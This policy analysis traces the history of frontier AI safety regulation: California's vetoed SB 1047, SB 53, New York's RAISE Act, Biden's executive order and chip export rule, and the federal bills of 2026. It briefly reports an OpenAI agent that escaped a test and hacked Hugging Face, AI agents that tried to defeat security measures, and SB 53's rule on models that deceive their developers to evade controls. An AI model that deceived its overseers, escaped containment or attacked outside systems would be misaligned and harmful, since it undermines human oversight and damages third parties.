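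Some of the fiercest arguments were about liability. Opponents said the bill would stifle small companies, although few small companies could spend $100 million on training one model. Some also claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, a claim that Transformer calls misleading. Kohler and Klaus point out that American law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products do not cause harm, so the bill mainly spelled out what that meant for AI and let the state act before anyone sued. But they also think the first version invited opposition by including unfamiliar legal language and penalties for perjury.

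The objection about open models was partly right. By August the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, which answered critics' complaint that nobody could shut down a model that strangers had downloaded. But the duty of care covered many copies that other people had modified, so the developer of an open model would have had to guard against changes it could neither see nor undo. Because the bill was vetoed, it is unknown whether a court would have found that unreasonable.

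In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill targeted. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

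The first of these objections was partly valid, since the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. But that is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom's veto left the state covering none. The objection about high-risk settings applies better to a law on hiring or lending than to one on catastrophes, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever its developer sells it.

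Newsom accepted the bill's purpose. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, adding that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. These statements made it harder for him to reject the next bill.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank) and Jennifer Tour Chayes (a dean at the University of California, Berkeley) led the group. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The group did not endorse any bill, but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach and said that evidence of AI's dangers had grown since its draft in March.

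Transformer found it ironic that the group, whose leaders included an opponent of SB 1047, mostly recommended the kinds of policy that Newsom had just vetoed. The main thing the group left out was any serious discussion of legal liability.

Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The bill at first required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments dated 5 September 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators made these cuts to address opponents' concerns.

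| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models, and large computing providers | All developers of such models, but most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Who can change the threshold | A state agency | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
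| Safety plan | Before training, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | The developer decides what it contains, then must publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability | No ban and no shutdown duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability for harm | The attorney general can seek damages | No new liability |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, mostly for actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
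| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the training computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Both bills also protected employees who report dangers, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers.

SB 53 contains some new ideas. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Industry had no obvious reason to ask for either rule, so both are good evidence that the drafters were learning, though from AI research rather than experience with SB 1047.

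Another new provision lets California accept incident reports that a company makes under similar federal rules. OpenAI had asked for a much broader exemption in August 2025, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that developers should count as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

### Disclosure without many safety duties

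SB 53 requires large developers to say how they test their models and what they do about the dangers, but it sets no minimum standard for either. Singer, who was also a lead writer of the expert report, and Phillips-Robins stress in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that a company must follow its plan once it has published one. This requirement improves on voluntary promises, which companies could break without penalty, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is harder to violate.

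Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, rating its coverage of three as partial, five as vague and two as absent. It says that SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance because it included a ban on dangerous releases, compulsory audits and a dedicated board. Some of the low marks matter little. For example, SB 53 was never meant to cover the two absent principles, which are the handling of training data and the ability to explain a model's decisions. But the analysis is right that the law shows the state what developers intend to do and gives it few ways to check whether they do it.

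SB 53 gives developers longer to report incidents than SB 1047 would have, and it covers fewer incidents. If a developer loses control of a model, SB 53 requires a report only when this causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. The OpenAI agent that escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met the law's narrow test for deception. SB 1047 would have covered behaviour that no user had asked for if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, a test the Hugging Face hack could have met more easily.

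### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047 inspired this bill too. The version legislators passed stayed closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 did. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power. It banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to report incidents within 72 hours, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

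Singer and Phillips-Robins thought that SB 53 might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could argue that New York should at least match California. But California's law also helped to limit what New York did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, but the penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. California's example was not the only influence, since AI companies had lobbied hard against the original version, but it gave Hochul a compromise that another Democratic governor had already signed.

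### Audits and the "kill switch" return

In 2026 California revived two of the ideas it had dropped. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organisations that check the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

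Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813's scheme as voluntary. That makes it much weaker than SB 1047's yearly audits, but it addresses a real weakness that critics pointed out in 2024, which was that auditors would have no established practices to audit against. California is now deciding who is qualified to audit before it requires anyone to hire them. Illinois has already passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

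On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order directs state agencies to work on the idea, but a binding duty on private developers would probably need a new law.

Events changed Newsom's mind more than the old bill did. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that tried to defeat security measures. SB 1047 still helped, because its text already contained a detailed shutdown duty when officials wanted one.

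### Leicht's predictions

Soon after the veto, Leicht predicted in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that it would damage safety policy well beyond California. The prediction about compute thresholds has so far been the least accurate. Leicht expected opponents of any later bill to quote Newsom's criticism of these thresholds, and thought they might now be "politically damaged goods". But a year later, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU also kept its threshold, and New York's bill used a similar measure, spending on computing power.

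SB 53's revenue test answered one complaint by sparing small companies most of the work, but it did not address the small but dangerous models that Newsom had said worried him. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, although government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Newsom accepted this gap in 2025, when the duties attached to the threshold were much lighter than in SB 1047, so the threshold itself was probably not his main reason for the 2024 veto.

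Leicht also expected the veto to give governments elsewhere an excuse to do nothing. They could say that if even California thought a safety law too costly, they certainly could not afford one. American states do not seem to have reasoned this way, since New York and Illinois both passed laws on frontier models within two years of the veto. The effect abroad is harder to judge, because governments that do nothing rarely explain why. In Europe, at least, those campaigning to delay the AI Act cited missing standards and worries about competitiveness, and did not need California's example.

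The record on polarisation is mixed. Before SB 1047, advocates could present safety rules as common sense that nobody seriously opposed. Leicht thought this was over and that any politician who took up the issue would now be choosing a fight. But the California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and Transformer reports that companies complained mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while three other business groups said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended it.

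Legislators may have been so united because SB 53 required so little. After the veto of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office published a statement from Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored the bill. Calvin said that the bill had inspired a national movement and that its supporters were "just getting started". Both sides came out of the fight with an organisation, and the division that Leicht foresaw appeared more among campaign funders than among legislators.

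Leicht claimed that SB 1047 had been the easiest fight safety advocates would ever have, because their opponents were not yet organised. Leicht predicted that opponents would be ready as soon as anyone proposed another bill, and this prediction came true within a year.

### The industry's political committees

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, technology companies and investors launched two super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta funded one for California. The other, Leading the Future, became the centre of a national network that supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules in place of state laws. It began with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife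 Anna were also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the plan was to make an example of politicians who promoted state rules. The cryptocurrency industry had shown how to do this in 2024, when its own super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars to reward allies and punish critics.

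Safety advocates built a rival network, Public First, with money from donors including Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company itself gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million that the two networks spent on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Stan gives slightly different figures: over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had not replaced a supporter of regulation with an opponent.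 Its spending did show that a legislator who writes a safety law can face an expensive opposition campaign.

The networks became more careful afterwards. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race was for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, and Leading the Future finished with a little over $20 million.

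These results do not prove that voters wanted AI safety laws. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them, so the party's poor showing explains much of the outcome. Many voters were also angry about data centres and jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates, but cryptocurrency committees supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million total.

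It is also unclear how much of this opposition SB 1047 created. Andreessen Horowitz and some trade groups had worked together against the bill, and the firm's founders paid for much of the later opposition, but they had defeated SB 1047 without a super PAC. By August 2025 they had newer reasons to form one, including hundreds of other state bills, the defeat of the moratorium in the Senate, and the success of the cryptocurrency campaign. The industry's donors probably learned from SB 1047 what state legislators were willing to pass, but they would have learned it from the RAISE Act a few months later anyway.

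The committees have not stopped states from adopting safety laws so far. Illinois and California both adopted new ones in the months after Bores's defeat. The threat may still deter some legislators from ever introducing a bill, and election results cannot show how many.

### Did the failed bill help?

The drafters of SB 53 learned mostly about tactics, as the drafters of the Affordable Care Act had from Clinton's failed health plan. Wiener dropped liability, concentrated the duties on the richest companies and built the bill on a report the governor had commissioned. This learning had limits. The experts wanted verification, and the first version of SB 53 included audits, but legislators removed them because of opposition, not new evidence.

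There is a better case that SB 1047 shifted the range of bills that legislators and Newsom would accept. SB 53 looked moderate next to SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases and carried penalties of tens of millions of dollars, and the Assembly committee's analysis introduced SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The veto also put pressure on Newsom, who had promised an alternative and could hardly reject one that followed his own experts' advice. A bill as mild as SB 53 might have passed in 2024 if anyone had proposed it, since it mostly required what large developers had already promised to do. But without the fight over SB 1047, Newsom would have had less reason to convene the experts or to sign a bill based on their work.

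The year's delay did less harm than it seems, because SB 1047's audits and largest penalties would not have applied until January 2026, and SB 53 took effect that same year. It was more harmful to lose the stronger duties, which were compulsory audits, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and a board with its own experts. By the end of 2026, California had recovered only a voluntary version of the audits and an order to work on the shutdown requirement.

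Those duties might not have lasted if Newsom had signed the bill. Companies could have challenged the compulsory disclosures, as xAI did in Colorado, and the Trump administration, which disliked even SB 53, would have had more reason to attack SB 1047. If the law had survived, it would have been very useful by the summer of 2026. When the Hugging Face hack became public, California could have had outside auditors inside the largest developers and an attorney general entitled to read their full safety plans.

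## Biden's AI order, the chip export rule and the federal bills of 2026

Congress passed no law on AI safety while Joe Biden was president, so his administration used its existing powers. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and a rule of January 2025 would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and his administration abandoned the chip rule four months later. The order was revoked mostly because the president changed, but the chip rule's own faults played a larger part in its end. Federal safety policy returned in 2026, when Trump asked developers for early access to their models and members of Congress wrote several bills. None of the bills had become law by early December.

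### The duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects including immigration, workers' rights, discrimination and privacy. The part closest to safety regulation required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

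These companies had to describe their plans, explain how they protected their models from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model, and it gave officials no power to stop them from doing so.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. The department could change the reporting thresholds without a new order, so the order's reporting requirement was easier to correct than Europe's rules on genetically modified plants.

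### The Defense Production Act and the revocation

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry during wars and emergencies. The act also lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on. The Commerce Department had long used that power to survey particular industries.

Republicans in Congress and technology trade groups objected that Congress had written the act to get weapons and supplies made, and that Biden was using it to regulate a civilian product in peacetime. The objection had some merit, because a survey normally happens once and this reporting duty was permanent. But the act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and asking 15 companies for information is a modest use of its powers. No court ruled on the question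 before Trump revoked the order.

The legal basis therefore did not cause the order's repeal, but the order's breadth may have contributed. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That complaint fits the sections on discrimination much better than the reporting duty. Safety advocates likewise had to defend the whole of the EU's AI Act to keep the part they wanted.

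On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. A narrower, better-drafted order might have lasted a little longer, but Trump would probably have revoked it too. He left Biden's order on building AI data centres in place for another six months, but he wanted data centres and had no similar reason to keep a reporting duty.

The order's more serious weakness was that any president could revoke it with a signature. Biden had little choice but to use an order, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and no bill was close to passing. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA have lasted fifty years without a statute, but the scientists bound by them had asked for restrictions, and no party had campaigned to repeal them.

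The duty ended at an unlucky time for the government's knowledge of AI. A few weeks later, in February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which by outside estimates was among the first models to exceed 10^26 operations.

### Chip quotas for most of the world

The Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in mid-January 2025, days before Biden left office. The US already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials worried that China could get around the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries, and that developers would build their largest data centres abroad. The new rule extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

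| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A quota for each country, with larger allowances for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | Largely barred |

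The rule measured the quotas in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. A tier 2 country's quota was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota. Large American cloud companies could apply for approval to build abroad, but with no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one tier 2 country.

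The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to models whose weights anyone could already download.

Nvidia and the software company Oracle attacked the rule immediately, saying it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. American software companies had made the same argument about encryption in the 1990s. The argument was weaker for chips in 2025, because China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own companies. But a quota lasting to 2027 gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives.

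The allies' complaint was harder to answer, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1 even though goods move freely within the EU. The European Commission objected publicly. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, faced a quota, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, faced none. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the quotas but keep the security requirements for data centres. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and lower the number of chips a buyer could import without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order into small ones.

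### The withdrawal in May 2025

The diffusion rule remained in place for almost four months after the change of president. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department complained that the rule imposed burdensome new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries that it had put in the second tier.

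Companies and allied governments, as well as Trump's supporters, had made these criticisms of the design. Since the new administration had kept other Biden export controls, the design faults probably mattered more here than they did for the 2023 order. But the administration also had another reason to drop the quotas. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week to announce large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both tier 2 countries. Without the quotas, the administration could offer chips in return for investment and political commitments, which would have been attractive even if the tiers had been better drawn.

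The older controls on China remained in a looser form. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The control on model weights ended with the diffusion rule.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name

Two days after the 2023 order, the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty.

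In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to be industry's main contact in the government, test for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The centre kept little of the institute's focus on wider social harms.

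The testing continued, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses that the centre's staff had found in their systems and that the companies had then fixed. The expertise therefore survived the change of president, as one would hope from the theory of policy feedback. The institute was easier to keep than the reporting duty because it forced nobody to do anything and its testers were useful to an administration worried about China.

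### Trump asks for early access

By the spring of 2026 the administration wanted to see new models before other people did. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls that draft nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June, while BGR describes the signed order as a scaled-back version.

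The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

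A law firm's analysis on Mondaq calls Trump's order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day. The departure was partial. Biden's order required companies to report their own test results, while Trump's lets officials examine the model, but only if the developer agrees. Trump's order also replaces the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do. This answers the common objection that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but the test covers only cyberattacks and is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

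### The draft of June and the bill of July

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

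The preemption drew most of the criticism. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) calls the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, had begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state before the text was public. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

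On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the draft into legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties grow with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Developer | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
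| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access |

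The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. California's SB 53 has no such requirements. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so a president could not do it by executive order.

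The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would probably have covered the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. That hack became public in the week the sponsors introduced the bill, and Representative Erin Houchin cited such an escape in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the sponsors used the hack more to argue for the bill than to design it. The text was ready by 22 July, and a month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still asking colleagues to add language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

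### Weaknesses in the July text

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the regulator to cover every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk and to account for improvements in algorithms. But those improvements let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could in time fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption also became outdated as technology improved. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by letting the European Commission move its threshold in either direction.

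Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable or medically useful model could pass even if its risk would alarm most people. A verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might encourage firms to become verifiers, but it removes one of their reasons to be careful.

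The new preemption clause covered only state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It did not affect laws on how people use AI or laws protecting children. But the sponsors' summary lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. It also gives no end date for the preemption, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls it a bold bet to displace those laws when the federal version might not survive review. The critique also notes that the sponsors had dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, even though employees are most likely to see an incident.

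Even so, safety groups thought the bill had improved. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, had worried about the June draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser credited the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions. The sponsors had asked for comments on a draft before introducing a bill and changed it within seven weeks, whereas Colorado's legislators asked for repairs only after passing their law and then took two years.

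### The Senate talks and the December bills

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they did not publish the bill's text.

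The talks had stopped by the end of September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In October the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the framework as comprehensive.

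The proposals became stricter after the election. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
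|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Overrides laws on model development for three years | The FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier-model part |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents | No committee vote; Trahan has revised it |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft, September | Overrides state laws | No published text |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger laws in place | Not passed |
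| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws in place | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat |

The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, despite the June order's promise not to create compulsory licensing. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Unless a statute backs such a demand, the next president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

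Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a bill that leaves state laws alone, though Trump could still veto it.

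### What the bills took from Biden's order

The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold as the 2023 order, 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and puts the same department in charge. Both call for information about tests for dangerous abilities and protection of model weights. Both include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control among the dangers they list.

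Most of this came through California. SB 1047 took its threshold from Biden's order, and SB 53 kept it. The FRONTIER Act follows SB 53 almost word for word in its definition of catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, and in its rule about models that deceive their developers. Trump could revoke Biden's order but not the state laws that had borrowed from it, so Congress could still copy their text.

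The bill's drafters left out some of the order's ideas, including the lower threshold for biological models and the duty to report large computing clusters. They also based the bill on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce, so the objection to using the Defense Production Act doesn't apply to it. Any statute would have avoided that objection, so avoiding it is only slight evidence that the drafters learned from the order.

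Revoking Biden's order does not seem to have made Congress more timid. The order asked for information, while the bills of December 2026 would let officials block a model. The bills' sponsors had seen more capable models and the incidents of that summer, which probably did more to change their minds than the order's short history. The revocation had a clearer effect on the politics of preemption. After January 2025 the states had the only binding American rules on frontier models, so safety groups had something to lose when Congress offered a federal law in exchange for preempting those rules. They fought the exchange until the main bills dropped it.

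## What the cases share and where they differ

Correcting the main fault in the first rule took a year in some of the eight cases and 36 years in one, and in another it has not happened yet. The table compares the cases on the five questions from the first section. The last column gives the time from the first rule to the first amendment, replacement or repeal that dealt with its main fault. Genetic engineering has two rows because the American and European rules had such different histories.

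| Case | Main design fault | Who lost and organised | Trace left | Next measure | Other explanations | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | A nuisance on almost every trip; no trial with private owners | Drivers, briefly; carmakers were already fighting airbags | Ban on interlocks and long buzzers until 2012 | Airbag rule of 1977, withdrawn in 1981 | Industry lobbying; a new president | 1 year |
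| Encryption export limits, 1992, and Clipper chip | Fixed key length while computers got faster; a device few wanted | Software companies and civil-liberties groups | A practised coalition; weak code still on websites in 2015 | Most limits lifted in 2000 | Foreign competition; security risk of any government access | 8 years |
| American rules on recombinant DNA, 1976 | No procedure for revision | Scientists, who also advised the regulator | A committee, and guidelines still in force | Looser guidelines from 1979 | Reassuring evidence about the risk | 2.5 years |
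| European rules on GMOs, 1990 | Regulation by technique | Companies and researchers using the technique | A market for GM-free food | Stricter law in 2001; exemption for many edited plants in 2026 | Mad cow disease; shoppers' attitudes | 36 years |
| GDPR, 2018, and Italy's ChatGPT ban | Slow cross-border enforcement; high costs for small firms | Businesses, most of them already organised | Privacy groups and officers with a stake in the law | Faster enforcement procedure; amendments under negotiation | Worry about European competitiveness | 7 years for the procedure |
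| EU AI Act, 2024 | Fixed start date, with standards unfinished | Manufacturers and other industries | AI Office, with its powers intact | High-risk duties postponed in 2026 | A general drive to simplify EU law | 2 years |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Vague definitions; assessments for many ordinary businesses | Lenders, technology firms and other employers | An example for supporters of preemption | Narrower law in 2026 | A lawsuit; a national campaign against state laws | 2 years |
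| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Unclear duties for open models; audits without established methods | Investors and trade groups | Legal text to copy; rival campaign groups | SB 53, mostly disclosure | Hundreds of other state bills | 1 year |
| Biden's AI order, 2023, and chip rule, 2025 | Any president could revoke the order; quotas for allies | Chip and cloud companies, allied governments | A testing centre; legal text to copy | Voluntary early access; federal bills | A new president | No federal law after 3 years |

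A short time in the last column does not always mean a good outcome. Congress got rid of the interlock within a year, but its limits on seat-belt reminders lasted 38 years. California replaced SB 1047 just as quickly, but the new law left out most of the duties safety advocates cared about.

### Patterns and exceptions

Bad rules were usually fixed faster where one body could amend them. The director of NIH could revise the American guidelines, while changing the European rules on GMOs required a new law approved by two institutions and most of the member governments. Encryption was an exception. The Clinton administration could have relaxed the export limits at any time without asking Congress, but they lasted eight years because officials wanted to keep them. Rules that are easy to amend can also be easy to abolish, as Biden's order shows. The same power that would have let a president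 correct it in a day let the next president revoke it just as quickly.

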